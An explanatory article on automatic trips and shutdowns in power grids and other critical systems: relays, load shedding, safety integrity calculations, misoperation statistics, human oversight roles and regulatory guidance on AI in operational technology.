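# Automatic shutdown decisions in power grids and other critical systems, made too fast for human review

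## Which decisions machines already make alone

Power grids, nuclear plants, pipelines and railways all contain devices that disconnect or stop equipment without human approval. A reactor's protection system drops the control rods when the chain reaction exceeds a limit. A train's brakes come on if the train passes a red signal. Engineers use the word "trip" for an automatic disconnection or shutdown that occurs when a measured value crosses a limit. Many trips are over in less than a tenth of a second, so people can only review them afterwards. People disagree about when that is acceptable, and for which kinds of machine.

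Most machines that act at this speed follow rules that engineers wrote and tested beforehand, and are not artificial intelligence in any current sense. Some of the older ones use magnetism to spin a metal cup. The electricity grid has a particularly wide range of them, from devices that act in hundredths of a second to control rooms that work in minutes and hours.

### Why a grid has limits

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the rotation of the heavy generators, which slow down. Grid frequency (normally 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe) depends on their speed, so it falls across the whole connected grid. Excess generation raises it.

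The energy in the spinning machines, called inertia, slows the fall in frequency. According to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's guide *Inertia and the Power Grid*, it can replace the power lost from a failed plant for a few seconds, while the controls at other plants detect the loss and raise their output. In Britain, the operator has to keep frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* (2019), which adds that frequency can leave that range for at most a minute after an unusually large loss and that the practical minimum is 47.5 Hz.

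A drop of two or three hertz in grid frequency can damage steam turbines. Engineers tune turbine blades to run at one speed, and at other speeds the blades can resonate, which fatigues the metal. PJM's *Relays* (2025), a training course from the company that runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, puts the tolerance at 10 minutes between 56 and 58.5 Hz and 60 minutes between 58.5 and 59.5 Hz. These are totals over the turbine's life, not limits for each disturbance.

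Voltage is more local. If it rises too high, the iron cores of generators and transformers saturate and overheat very quickly. If it falls too low, motors stall and draw even more current, and the voltage of a whole area can collapse. Reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains magnetic fields in equipment instead of doing work, holds voltage up. A generator that loses its own magnetic field stops supplying reactive power and starts to absorb it, which harms both the generator and nearby machines.

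The most common threat is a short circuit (a "fault") caused by lightning, ice, a falling tree, a car or a squirrel. A very large current then flows through equipment that wasn't designed to carry it. If nothing interrupts that current quickly, it destroys hardware and can throw nearby generators out of sync with the rest of the grid. The effect on customers ranges from a flicker, to a local or deliberate power cut, to the loss of the entire grid. After a total loss, operators must restart the grid from the few plants that can start without outside power.

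### From a short circuit to an open breaker

Suppose lightning strikes a transmission line between two substations, A and B. Each end of the line has a protective relay, a device that measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. The relay cannot handle thousands of amperes directly, so instrument transformers first scale the line's current and voltage down in fixed proportion, to a few amperes and about a hundred volts.

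The relay then divides voltage by current to get the circuit's impedance. On a line of known construction, impedance grows with length, so the result shows roughly how far away the fault is. In normal service the customers' load keeps the impedance high. A short circuit bypasses the load, and the impedance drops inside the relay's preset reach. PJM's course describes an instantaneous zone covering about 90 per cent of the line. The zone excludes the last tenth because the measurement is not precise enough to tell a fault just before substation B from one just past it, and tripping for a fault on the next line would cut off healthy equipment.

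Covering that last stretch at full speed takes a message between the two ends. In a common arrangement, the permissive overreaching scheme, engineers set both relays to reach beyond the far end of the line, and each one trips only if two conditions hold together:

trip at A = (fault measured within reach at A) AND (trip signal received from B)

The relays at A and B communicate and decide whether to disconnect the line without human involvement. If the fault is on the line, both relays detect it, each sends the signal, and both ends open. If the fault is beyond B, the relay at A still detects it, but the relay at B responds only to faults in the direction of A, so it sends no signal and the line stays in service. The signal travels by optical fibre, microwave, telephone circuit or the power conductors themselves. Between faults, the transmitter sends a steady "guard" tone to show that the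 channel works. In the audio-tone version, a receiver accepts a trip signal only if it follows the guard tone and the change between them takes no more than several hundred milliseconds.

Other schemes can act on either a message or a local measurement, without needing both. In a direct transfer trip, the message opens the distant breaker with no confirming measurement at the receiving end. This helps when the far end cannot measure the problem, but PJM lists as a drawback that interference on the channel, or a mistake by someone testing the equipment, can disconnect a healthy line.

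Once its trip conditions are met, the relay sends battery current through the breaker's trip coil and the breaker's contacts open. *Redundancy of Protection System Elements* (2009), a technical paper from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, gives an example that allows two electrical cycles for the relay and two for the breaker. The total is about 67 milliseconds at 60 Hz.

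Because breakers sometimes stick, the trip command also starts a timer. If fault current is still flowing after 7 to 10 cycles, a backup scheme opens every adjacent breaker and, where necessary, sends a direct trip to the far end. This clears the fault but also disconnects several healthy circuits. If the first breaker opens properly, the line may be back within seconds, because most faults on overhead lines vanish once the current stops. Another relay recloses the breaker automatically. On PJM's 500 kV lines, it does so once, within about five seconds.

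At every stage, a system can fail to shut down when there is danger (a missed trip) or shut down when there is none (a spurious trip). NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) calls resistance to missed trips "dependability" and resistance to spurious trips "security". Adding a second relay makes missed trips less likely but spurious trips more likely, because either relay can trip wrongly. No setting eliminates both errors, and people choose the balance between them long before a fault occurs.

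### The ladder of response times

Fault clearing is the fastest of the common automatic actions in the table. The fault and generator figures come from NERC and PJM. The range for voltage control comes from *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how AI agents might fit into energy systems. The entries for remedial action schemes and load-shedding relays are typical engineering values, which vary with the design.

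| Action | What sets it off | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and breaker clear a line fault | Low impedance or unbalanced current | About 4 cycles (0.07 s) |
| Backup clears the fault after a breaker sticks | Current still flowing when the timer ends | About 12 cycles (0.2 s) |
| Slower relay clears a fault at the line's far end, with no message channel | Fault outside the instantaneous zone | About 22 cycles (0.37 s) |
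| Generator trip, internal fault | Current entering differs from current leaving | About 1 cycle for the relay, plus the breaker |
| Remedial action scheme | A named breaker opens, or a line overloads | Under a second where stability is at stake |
| Automatic load shedding | Frequency below a set threshold | A fraction of a second after the threshold |
| Generator trip, low frequency | 57.5 Hz in PJM's area | After 5 s |
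| Automatic voltage control | Voltage drifting from its target | Seconds to minutes |
| Operator action | Alarms, displays, telephone calls | Minutes and longer |

A generator trip opens a breaker, cuts the machine's field current and shuts off the turbine's steam, water or gas. The plant's staff then manage the machine as it slows to a stop. For some less urgent problems, the relay first raises an alarm and trips the unit only if the condition worsens before anyone has corrected it.

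Unlike the relays that clear faults, remedial action schemes disconnect equipment that has nothing wrong with it. Their logic has the form "if breaker X trips, then open Y and Z". Suppose a power station has two outgoing lines and one is out for maintenance. If the other trips, the station can no longer deliver its power and may become unstable, so the scheme opens the generator's breaker at once. Engineers have to foresee each such case. In PJM's area, PJM and the line's owner study the proposed scheme together, and the owner obtains approval from the regional reliability organisation. Dispatchers order a scheme enabled or disabled as conditions change, but once enabled it acts without anyone's approval.

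Load shedding means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Operators can order it by telephone or remote control (manual load shedding), or falling frequency can trigger it automatically. In automatic load shedding, relays in many substations each measure frequency and open local circuits at their own threshold, without a central command. IEEE Electrification (2022), an engineering magazine, reports that the first threshold in most of the United States is 59.5 Hz. Companies in PJM's area must be able to drop 25 to 30 per cent of their peak demand, in steps of 5 or 10 per cent. Britain has nine steps, and the first, at 48.8 Hz, is meant to disconnect 5 per cent of demand. The companies decide in advance which customers are on the circuits that the relays open.

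The steps exist because nobody knows beforehand how large the shortage will be. If the first cut restores the balance, frequency levels off and the later relays don't operate. Version 2 of the continent-wide standard, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, required a design that could handle a shortfall of up to 25 per cent of the load. Frequency had to stay above a prescribed curve for 60 seconds or until it settled between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

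The thresholds are also deliberately ordered to disconnect customers first and generators last. A power station that disconnects at 57.5 Hz to protect its turbine blades removes supply when supply is already short, which lowers the frequency further and brings the next station closer to its own limit. A chain of disconnections in which each makes the next more likely is called a cascade. PJM tells trainees who reach that point that they will need their "Black Start Restoration" guide.

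NERC separates protection, which disconnects equipment, from control, which mostly adjusts it to stay within limits. Voltage control is in the second category. Automatic regulators on individual generators correct voltage continuously, while slower central schemes coordinate many devices across an area. A disconnection can be much harder to undo than a bad adjustment, which can often be reversed a moment later.

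By the time a dispatcher reads the first alarm, protective relays have usually cleared the fault by disconnecting the line. The dispatcher still has to relieve overloads on the lines that picked up the flow, collect relay records, send a crew to patrol the route, and decide whether to try re-energizing the line.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on automation classify automated systems by the role a person plays in their decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply the usual terms for these roles to critical infrastructure in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*.

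With a human in the loop, the action cannot happen until a person approves it. One grid example is restoring service after an outage, and substations already enforce a version of this in hardware. Protection equipment can disconnect a large transformer without human approval, but a lockout relay then holds the breakers open until someone resets the relay by hand. PJM's guidance is that qualified staff should normally inspect the transformer first.

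With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In transformer temperature protection, for example, a relay starts extra cooling as the windings heat up, then raises an alarm, and trips the transformer at a higher temperature. Between the alarm and the trip, an operator may have time to shift load elsewhere. When the trip comes four cycles after the measurement, a person who is formally "on the loop" can't intervene and only learns of the trip afterward.

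In out-of-the-loop systems, such as line protection, nobody takes part while the action runs. Sharma and Pursiainen put millisecond balancing and the prevention of cascading failures in this category because people are physically too slow, provided that designers have assured safety beforehand. They call the category "fully AI-automated", which is misleading for present grids, where conventional relays do this work. They also describe a fourth arrangement, human in command, in which people set the goals, limits and escalation rules within which the machine operates. A relay engineer who chooses a threshold does something similar, so even the fastest trip depends on a human decision, made months or years earlier by somebody who could not know the circumstances.

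### Fixed rules, learned controllers and agents

How much people decide in advance depends on the kind of machine. In fixed-rule automation, they set and test the response to each input beforehand. Protective relays, remedial action schemes and load-shedding relays all work this way, and they act within milliseconds to a few seconds. A modern relay contains a microprocessor, but its software follows logic that an engineer can write on a page.

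A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually on a simulated grid, and adjusts itself towards those that score well. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it may be hard to state in words. Zhang and colleagues class a trained controller with equipment because engineers can freeze it, test it, and seal the version they tested. No test can try every combination of continuous measurements from thousands of points, so their phrase "exhaustively testable" is too generous for a neural network that takes such inputs. But a frozen controller will at least give the same answer to the same input.

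An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and uses tools to carry them out. Given a goal such as relieving an overload, it might gather weather and maintenance data, run a solver, find that no solution exists, relax a constraint and try again. Its behaviour on a given day depends on the information it has read, its memory of earlier sessions and the tools available to it, so engineers cannot test a fixed version and lock it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents do not belong in protection or in the fastest frequency control, where engineers need identical behaviour every time. They consider agents useful on timescales of minutes to days. They also sketch one faster arrangement, in which an agent runs voltage control or battery scheduling at seconds to minutes inside an action envelope, the set of actions, with limits, that people have authorised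 a machine to take without human approval. This is a design argument rather than a field result, as the few grid agents they cite work only on simulators.

Control rooms already use machine learning, mostly to advise operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of the Texas grid, describes models that improve forecasts and give operators recommendations in real time. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), from a US national laboratory, also keeps human expertise in the loop. A manager at the chipmaker Nvidia told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that people will stay in the loop "for now". The operator still formally decides whether to open a breaker, but advice can steer that decision, particularly when the operator has two minutes and no second opinion.

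### Where the disagreement lies

Some people accept machine-speed shutdown where the rule has been fixed and tested in advance, and are wary of anything less predictable. Others want a person to approve a disconnection wherever the physical process is slow enough to allow it, because rules misfire in situations their designers did not foresee. Advocates of learned systems and agents reply that conditions on a modern grid change too quickly for written rules or human attention, and would give such systems authority to act within set limits.

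There is disagreement over how much time is available for human review, and over how reliably one alarm, or several together, indicates real danger. It is also disputed whether many trips (automatic shutdowns), each correct by its own rule, keep the grid as a whole safe. Another dispute is over the safe state, the condition designers make a system enter when something goes wrong. This is usually "off", which protects a transformer well enough but may not protect a patient on a home ventilator.

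## The case for automatic action with rules fixed in advance

Protection engineers tend to see a relay as carrying out a decision people have already made. Before a line goes into service, engineers spend weeks or months on the relay's settings. They simulate faults at many points along the line, compare figures with the company that owns the next substation, and revise the settings. A dispatcher who had to approve the same trip would have about 67 milliseconds. On this view, people should make the decision at design time, when they can think it through, test it and revise it.

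People can also be held accountable for an automatic decision when its rule is fixed in advance. One person writes the relay's setting and another reviews it. The relay records the currents and voltages when it operates, so investigators can compare what it did with what the rule required. A decision that an operator made under pressure is much harder to reconstruct. ReliabilityFirst is responsible for grid reliability in much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region. According to its *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026), its staff arrange peer review of companies' reports of wrong relay operations, press for a root cause and follow the correction until it is complete.

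Neighbouring companies on a shared grid can also plan around fixed rules. Staged load shedding, for example, works only because every company knows the others' thresholds.

The argument for fixed rules requires only that a few measurable quantities distinguish danger from normal service well enough for someone to write the rule down, as they usually do for a short circuit on a power line.

### The action envelope

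A relay can only open a breaker. A controller that runs a large battery or sets voltages across a region can take thousands of different actions, and nobody can write and test a response to each situation it will meet. The argument for fixing rules at design time then applies to the limits on the controller's actions. People set those limits in advance, and the controller chooses within them.

For a battery, the envelope might allow up to 20 megawatts of charging or discharging, changes of no more than 2 megawatts per second, and a charge level between 20 and 80 per cent. It might also forbid the controller to open any breaker. A small fixed program sits between the controller and the battery and discards every command outside these limits. If the controller loses its measurements or keeps sending forbidden commands, the program switches the battery to a preset schedule and alerts a named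 engineer.

The checking program has to be separate from the controller. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a limit into a language model's prompt does not enforce it, and that a penalty during training discourages a forbidden action without ruling it out. They would widen a machine's autonomy only where each safety property has a measurable signal, a control action specified beforehand and a person to whom problems are referred. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial on a grid. Sharma and Pursiainen find similar ideas in official documents. The EU's AI Act calls for built-in constraints, where relevant, that a high-risk system cannot override, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses using non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls.

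Actions inside the envelope should also be reversible. Engineers have examined a relay's single action in advance, but nobody has examined each choice a controller makes, so someone must be able to undo it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, lists reversibility among five criteria for granting autonomy, along with consequence, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to attackers. On a grid, a change to a battery's output or a voltage target is easy to reverse. Tripping a large steam plant does not qualify as reversible, because the plant may need many hours to return to service. Disconnecting customers is a doubtful case, since a breaker can close again within seconds but some of the harm to customers may be permanent.

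A series of actions can be hard to reverse even if each one is reversible. A controller can discharge a battery in small steps, each easy to undo, and leave it empty an hour later when the grid needs it. The envelope therefore needs limits on totals as well as on single commands. Actions that fail the test stay outside the envelope, and a fixed-rule device with its own safety case carries them out.

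### A safety case for one shutdown function

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For automatic shutdowns, much of the evidence comes from following two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and gas terminals. Railways and nuclear plants have related standards. Grid relays mostly follow separate rules, but the same reasoning applies to them.

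Suppose a gas pipeline at 70 bar feeds a town's network through a control valve that reduces the pressure, and the town's pipes can safely hold 8 bar. If the valve sticks open, the pipes could burst. The shutdown function closes the isolation valves within two seconds if the pressure downstream passes 8 bar. A real case would also state the pipe volumes, gas flows and temperatures for which two seconds is fast enough, because the argument holds only under those conditions.

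The engineers next work out how much the function has to reduce the risk. Say that maintenance records show the control valve sticking open about once in ten years, and that the company and the safety authority will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. Then:

allowed probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency / demand frequency = 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

This trip may fail on at most one in a thousand "demands", or occasions when it has to act. To calculate that limit, somebody has to write down how often a fatal accident is acceptable. Signing such a figure is uncomfortable, and operators who decide on the spot rarely make that judgment so explicit.

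The standards group such targets into safety integrity levels, or SILs. The levels below apply to functions called on to act no more than once a year.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

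The gas station needs safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The level determines how reliable the hardware must be and how rigorously the team must write the specification, develop the software and check both. The rigor is needed because nobody can look up a failure rate for a mistake in a specification.

Pressure sensors feed a logic unit, which holds the isolation valves open against springs and releases them when the pressure is too high. The springs also close the valves if the power fails or a cable breaks. Many faults therefore cause a shutdown without anyone having to detect them. Others stay hidden, such as a sensor that freezes at a normal reading or a valve that seizes after standing open for a year. Technicians look for these with a proof test, in which they simulate high pressure and check that the valves close.

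People outside the project then assess the work. IEC 61508 calls for greater independence as the safety integrity level rises, from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation. The case also has to remain valid after commissioning. The team has to return to the analysis when someone changes the 8 bar limit, updates the software or connects a new district to the network, and also when a technician switches on a bypass for a test. IEC 61511 also calls for the owner to compare actual demands and failures with the assumed ones. If the control valve sticks every two years instead of every ten, the old target is wrong by a factor of five.

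### Working out the chance of failure

Suppose one measuring channel develops dangerous, undetected faults at a rate of 2 per million hours, and technicians test it once a year. Just after a test, the chance that it has a hidden fault is close to zero. Just before the next one, it is roughly the fault rate (λ) times the test interval (T). The average is half of that:

λT / 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088

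A single channel falls just inside SIL 2, but its average probability of failure on demand is almost nine times the gas station's target. The formula also assumes that the test finds every hidden fault. If the yearly test finds only 90 per cent of them, and the rest remain until a ten-year overhaul, the average nearly doubles to 0.017.

The usual remedy is voting. With three channels and a rule that any two can order a shutdown, the measurement fails only if at least two channels have hidden faults at the same time. There are three possible pairs, each with probability (λt)² at time t after the test. Averaged over the year, this comes to:

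λ²T² = 0.0175² ≈ 0.0003

That is almost thirty times better than one channel, provided that the faults are independent, and some of them won't be. One technician may calibrate all three sensors against the same bad gauge, or ice may block the pipe that they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they usually allow for it by assuming that a fraction of all faults, β, disables every channel together. With β at 5 per cent, the additional term is:

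βλT / 2 = 0.05 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.0004

The total is about 0.0007, of which the shared cause contributes 0.0004. A fourth channel would bring the independent term close to zero but would not reduce the shared-cause term. The team would gain more by making the channels different from one another, with sensors from two manufacturers, separate pipework, and different technicians testing on different dates.

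This result covers only the measurement, but the function also depends on valves. A single isolation valve with the same fault rate would add 0.0088 and cancel the benefit of voting. Two valves in series, either of which can stop the gas, add about 0.0005. The total is 0.0012, still above the target. Testing every six months lowers it to about 0.0005, which meets the target. These totals leave out the logic unit, which usually adds little.

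The margin depends heavily on β, the figure engineers know least well. If β were 10 per cent, the same design would come out at 0.00096, barely inside the limit. IEC 61508 offers a scored checklist for estimating β, with questions about separation, diversity and training. The checklist is sensible, but its score is weak evidence for most of a numerical claim.

Software research gives a reason to expect the independent figure to be too optimistic. Ghanem describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 programs, written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. An earlier model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee expresses this as a covariance. If a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities that two devices fail in situation x, then:

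chance that both fail = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

If two relays each fail once in 1,000 ordinary situations but half the time in the rare situations that make up 1 per cent of cases, each fails about 0.6 per cent of the time overall. Multiplying the two rates predicts a joint failure in 0.0036 per cent of cases, but the true figure is 0.25 per cent, about 70 times higher. Buying the second relay from another company does not help if both often fail in the same rare situations.

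### Missed trips and spurious trips

Voting also changes how often a system shuts down for no reason. Suppose each channel sends false trip signals at a rate of 5 per million hours, technicians repair the channel within a day, and, as before, 5 per cent of false signals affect all channels at once. The table compares four arrangements with yearly testing and covers only the measuring channels.

| Channels that must agree to trip | Probability of a missed trip on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
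|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.0088 | 23 years |
| Either of two | 0.0005 | 12 years |
| Both of two | 0.017 | About 450 years |
| Any two of three | 0.0007 | About 450 years |

Letting either of two channels trip the plant favours dependability but causes twice as many false shutdowns as a single channel. Requiring both to agree favours security but roughly doubles the missed trips. Two-out-of-three voting has nearly as few missed trips as the first design and nearly as few false shutdowns as the second, which is why designers of reactors and chemical plants like it. However, the third channel costs money, and the advantage shrinks while one channel is out of service for testing.

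Relay settings involve the same trade-off. At the ReliabilityFirst workshop, engineers from the relay manufacturer SEL described damage inside a transformer's tap changer, the mechanism that adjusts its voltage. The main relay compared the currents entering and leaving the transformer and was set to trip if they differed by enough. Instrument errors and the tap changer produce some difference even in a healthy transformer, and because the relay had to tolerate this, it responded slowly to a small internal fault. A feature meant to prevent false trips delayed it further. The engineers replayed a recording of the fault into a relay with an additional element that responds to imbalance between the three phases and ignores ordinary load. That element operated four cycles earlier, even with a deliberate two-cycle delay to guard against false trips. SEL sells such relays, but the test used data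 from a real fault, and its engineers recommend using the two methods together.

ReliabilityFirst's *Protection System Misoperations* weighs equipment damage from a failure to operate against wider outages from tripping too often. The right balance also depends on the state of the grid. When the grid is lightly loaded, power flows around a line that has tripped without cause and few people notice, but when neighbouring lines are already close to their limits, the same false trip can start a cascade. A relay with one fixed setting does not adjust for this difference.

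### How often relays get it wrong

North American companies have to report relay "misoperations", which are missed, late or spurious trips. NERC's *M-9 Protection System Misoperations Rate* defines the rate as misoperations divided by all protection system operations. For 2024, NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) lists 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 operations, a rate of 5.6 per cent. In 2020 there were 1,170 misoperations and 18,296 operations, or 6.4 per cent.

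The misoperation rate varies widely by region. On the same counts, it is about 4.3 per cent for Texas and 12 per cent for the north-eastern region. In the north-east, floods, repeated faults on equipment awaiting repair and one company's new reporting criteria raised the number of misoperations while total operations fell. For the west, the *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) from WECC, the regional reliability body, gives 4.55 per cent, the region's lowest rate in five years.

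Regional figures for 2025 suggest little change. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a misoperation rate of 4.3 per cent for the fourth quarter, or 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6 per cent for the central region in 2024 and projects a similar one for 2025. ReliabilityFirst describes its rate as roughly constant since 2022.

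The 5.6 per cent misoperation rate can't be compared directly with the target of one failure in a thousand, because it includes spurious trips, which can occur when no fault exists. In the north-eastern region, about half of misoperations have historically been of that kind. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study for the US Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how often relays fail to clear real faults, and a much better measure of how often the grid loses healthy equipment.

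The causes of misoperations are harder to reconcile with the design-time argument, because many are mistakes by people who had time to think. NERC attributes 43 per cent of the 2024 misoperations to human performance: 26 per cent to incorrect settings, 9 per cent to equipment that staff left in the wrong condition, and 4 per cent each to design errors and logic errors. Incorrect settings are also the most common cause in the ReliabilityFirst region, where they have been increasing since 2023. The failure-on-demand formula does not account for these mistakes, because it covers hardware that wears out or breaks at random and assumes that the rule itself is right.

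Defenders of fixed rules can reply that a wrong setting can at least be found and fixed. A reviewer can catch it before the line goes into service, or an engineer can correct it permanently after one bad trip. But companies have to allow time for the checks. MRO, the reliability body for the central region, reports that compressed construction schedules contribute to misoperations when crews put protection schemes into service without thorough validation.

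Misoperations matter most when something else has already gone wrong. NERC analysed 60 significant transmission events in 2024 and found misoperations in 34 of them, compared with 46 of 70 the year before. This does not show that the relays caused the events, but misoperations would be unlikely to appear in more than half of the serious cases if they were harmless.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

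The main objection to fixed rules is that a safety case covers only the hazards its authors thought of. The gas station's case does not cover, for instance, an attacker who falsifies all three pressure readings, unless somebody raised that possibility during the analysis. Sharma and Pursiainen make the same objection to AI systems, which may fall back on brittle routines in situations outside their training. A relay is worse off in one respect, because it can only follow a fixed routine.

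According to SEL's account at the ReliabilityFirst workshop, Brazil's blackout of 15 August 2023 began when an error in protection logic tripped a healthy 500 kV line while the north-east was exporting power close to its limit. Planners normally design a grid to survive the loss of one line, but voltage collapsed because wind and solar plants supported it far less than predicted by the models their owners had submitted to the grid operator. About half a second later, a scheme that separates parts of the grid when they fall out of step opened four more 500 kV lines.

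Other relays then treated a power swing as a short circuit and tripped their lines. When groups of generators swing against each other, the impedance that a relay measures can drift into the range that normally indicates a short circuit. Engineers distinguish the two by speed, because a fault changes the reading almost instantly and a swing changes it gradually. But wind and solar plants connect through power electronics and contribute little inertia, so swings are faster on a grid that has many of them. In Brazil, the reading crossed the zone used to time the change in less than half a cycle, too fast for some relays to identify it as a swing. Those relays applied their rule correctly, but the rule assumed slower swings.

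The first reply is defence in depth, which means placing several different barriers between a fault and a disaster so that no single barrier has to cover every case. A strength of simple rules is that they can work whatever the cause of a fault. In Brazil, load-shedding relays, which respond to falling frequency, disconnected 31 per cent of total demand after the earlier layers had failed. But layers fail together when they rest on the same assumption, just as three sensors fail together when they share a blocked pipe. The Brazilian planning studies and swing detectors were both based on outdated expectations of how a grid with so much wind and solar power would behave. On the Iberian peninsula in April 2025, the defence plan was built mainly around falling frequency, but the collapse began with rising voltage.

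Periodic review is the other part of the reply. After the Brazilian blackout, engineers adjusted the plant models until the simulation matched the recorded voltage, which gives later studies a sounder basis. In North America, a working group update from NERC (2026) describes a new annual report that will analyse misoperations in depth for protection engineers. The first edition is due by the end of 2026.

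Reviewers usually need an event to learn from, and the grid is changing quickly. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's assessment of 2025, reports two occasions that year when data centres cut their own demand by more than 1,000 megawatts. Load-shedding relays address the opposite problem, a sudden loss of generation. NERC also warns that the growing number of automatic devices is creating rules and interdependencies that are hard to manage.

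Some rules become outdated faster than others. A relay that compares the current entering a line with the current leaving it relies on physics that does not change when solar farms replace coal plants. A swing detector or a remedial action scheme relies on a model of how the whole grid behaves, so changes in the grid can make its safety case obsolete even if every component still passes its yearly test.

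## The case for keeping a person in the decision

People who want a human in the loop start from a weakness of relays, which do not check whether the assumptions behind their rules still hold. An operator can notice that a situation is not the one the rule was written for, and can stop to investigate.

Automatic reclosing restores power to a line a few seconds after a fault, because most faults on overhead lines vanish once the current stops. On a hot, windy day, however, the fault may be a broken conductor lying in dry grass, and re-energising it can start a fire. The relay measures current and voltage, so it cannot detect the grass. Electricity companies in fire-prone regions therefore switch off automatic reclosing in dangerous weather and send someone to look at the line. Somebody had to notice this problem before anyone could write a rule for it, though defenders of fixed rules can fairly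 answer that the practice is now a rule too.

Operators also know about harms that no sensor measures. Suppose a transformer is overloaded and disconnecting either of two circuits would relieve it. The circuits carry the same load, so a controller that measures only load will treat them as equal, but an operator who has just spoken to the fire service knows that one supplies the pumps firefighters are using.

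Finally, a person can answer for the result, whether or not the law would hold them liable. The engineer who set a relay can explain the general rule, but only someone present at the time can explain why it was right to apply the rule, or refuse to, in that case.

The case for human approval depends on the operator knowing something that the machine does not. If the screen shows only the readings that the machine has already used, approval adds little except delay. Human judgment can also make things worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as designed. Operators saw a high water level in one vessel, wrongly concluded that the reactor's cooling system was too full, and cut the flow back. About half the core melted. Anyone arguing for human approval therefore has to do so for particular decisions and explain what a person can add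 to each.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries set out a version of this view in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with partners including the Australian Cyber Security Centre. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

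The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They warn that such models can produce plausible but false information, and that AI more generally may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. This would rule out letting most current AI agents decide on an emergency shutdown, since they are usually built on language models.

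For other kinds of AI, the agencies advise owners to limit, rather than ban, its active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. If a system only makes recommendations, these can go through the process a company already uses to approve changes. The agencies advise more caution with systems that act, because a problem can grow before operators know about it. Where AI is changing the control logic itself, they want companies to build in points at which a person has to step in. These could be marked by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the state of the plant.

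In a water-pumping station, a machine-learning controller might adjust pump speeds freely within a set range. If the reading from a separate pressure gauge differed from the controller's by more than a fixed amount, the pumps would stay at their current speed until an engineer approved the next change. The engineer would then review a few doubtful cases a month instead of every adjustment.

The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide beforehand how poor the AI's performance must be before that happens, and emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. On a transmission line, the only fallback fast enough to clear a fault is a conventional relay, which is fixed-rule automation, so a person is a realistic fallback only for slower work.

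Companies may not always know that a trained model is now making a decision. According to CISA and its partners, some local controllers already run small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. The agencies also say that some manufacturers sell industrial devices with AI built in. They advise buyers to use their contracts to demand details of these features and the ability to turn them off.

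All of this advice is voluntary. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations is not a reliability standard either, so companies cannot violate it.

### Which machines the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties, mostly for systems that it classes as high-risk, but it almost certainly does not cover an ordinary protective relay. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the Act's definition, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and add that not every automated decision-making system meets it. A relay only follows logic that an engineer wrote. According to Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on rules that only people have defined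 for executing operations automatically.

Neither passage mentions relays, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A relay that uses a neural network, trained on recordings of past faults, to decide whether to trip would be a harder case. It would probably count as AI even if it opened the same breaker for the same faults as a conventional relay. CISA and its partners draw the boundary differently, including conventional control logic and some safety shutdown systems in a broad category of AI that does not use machine learning. Their guidance, however, focuses on machine learning systems and language models.

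In the EU AI Act's critical-infrastructure category, an AI system is high-risk only if it is intended as a "safety component" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission reads this as covering only companies that a member state has designated as critical under a separate EU law. The same shutdown program could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small local one.

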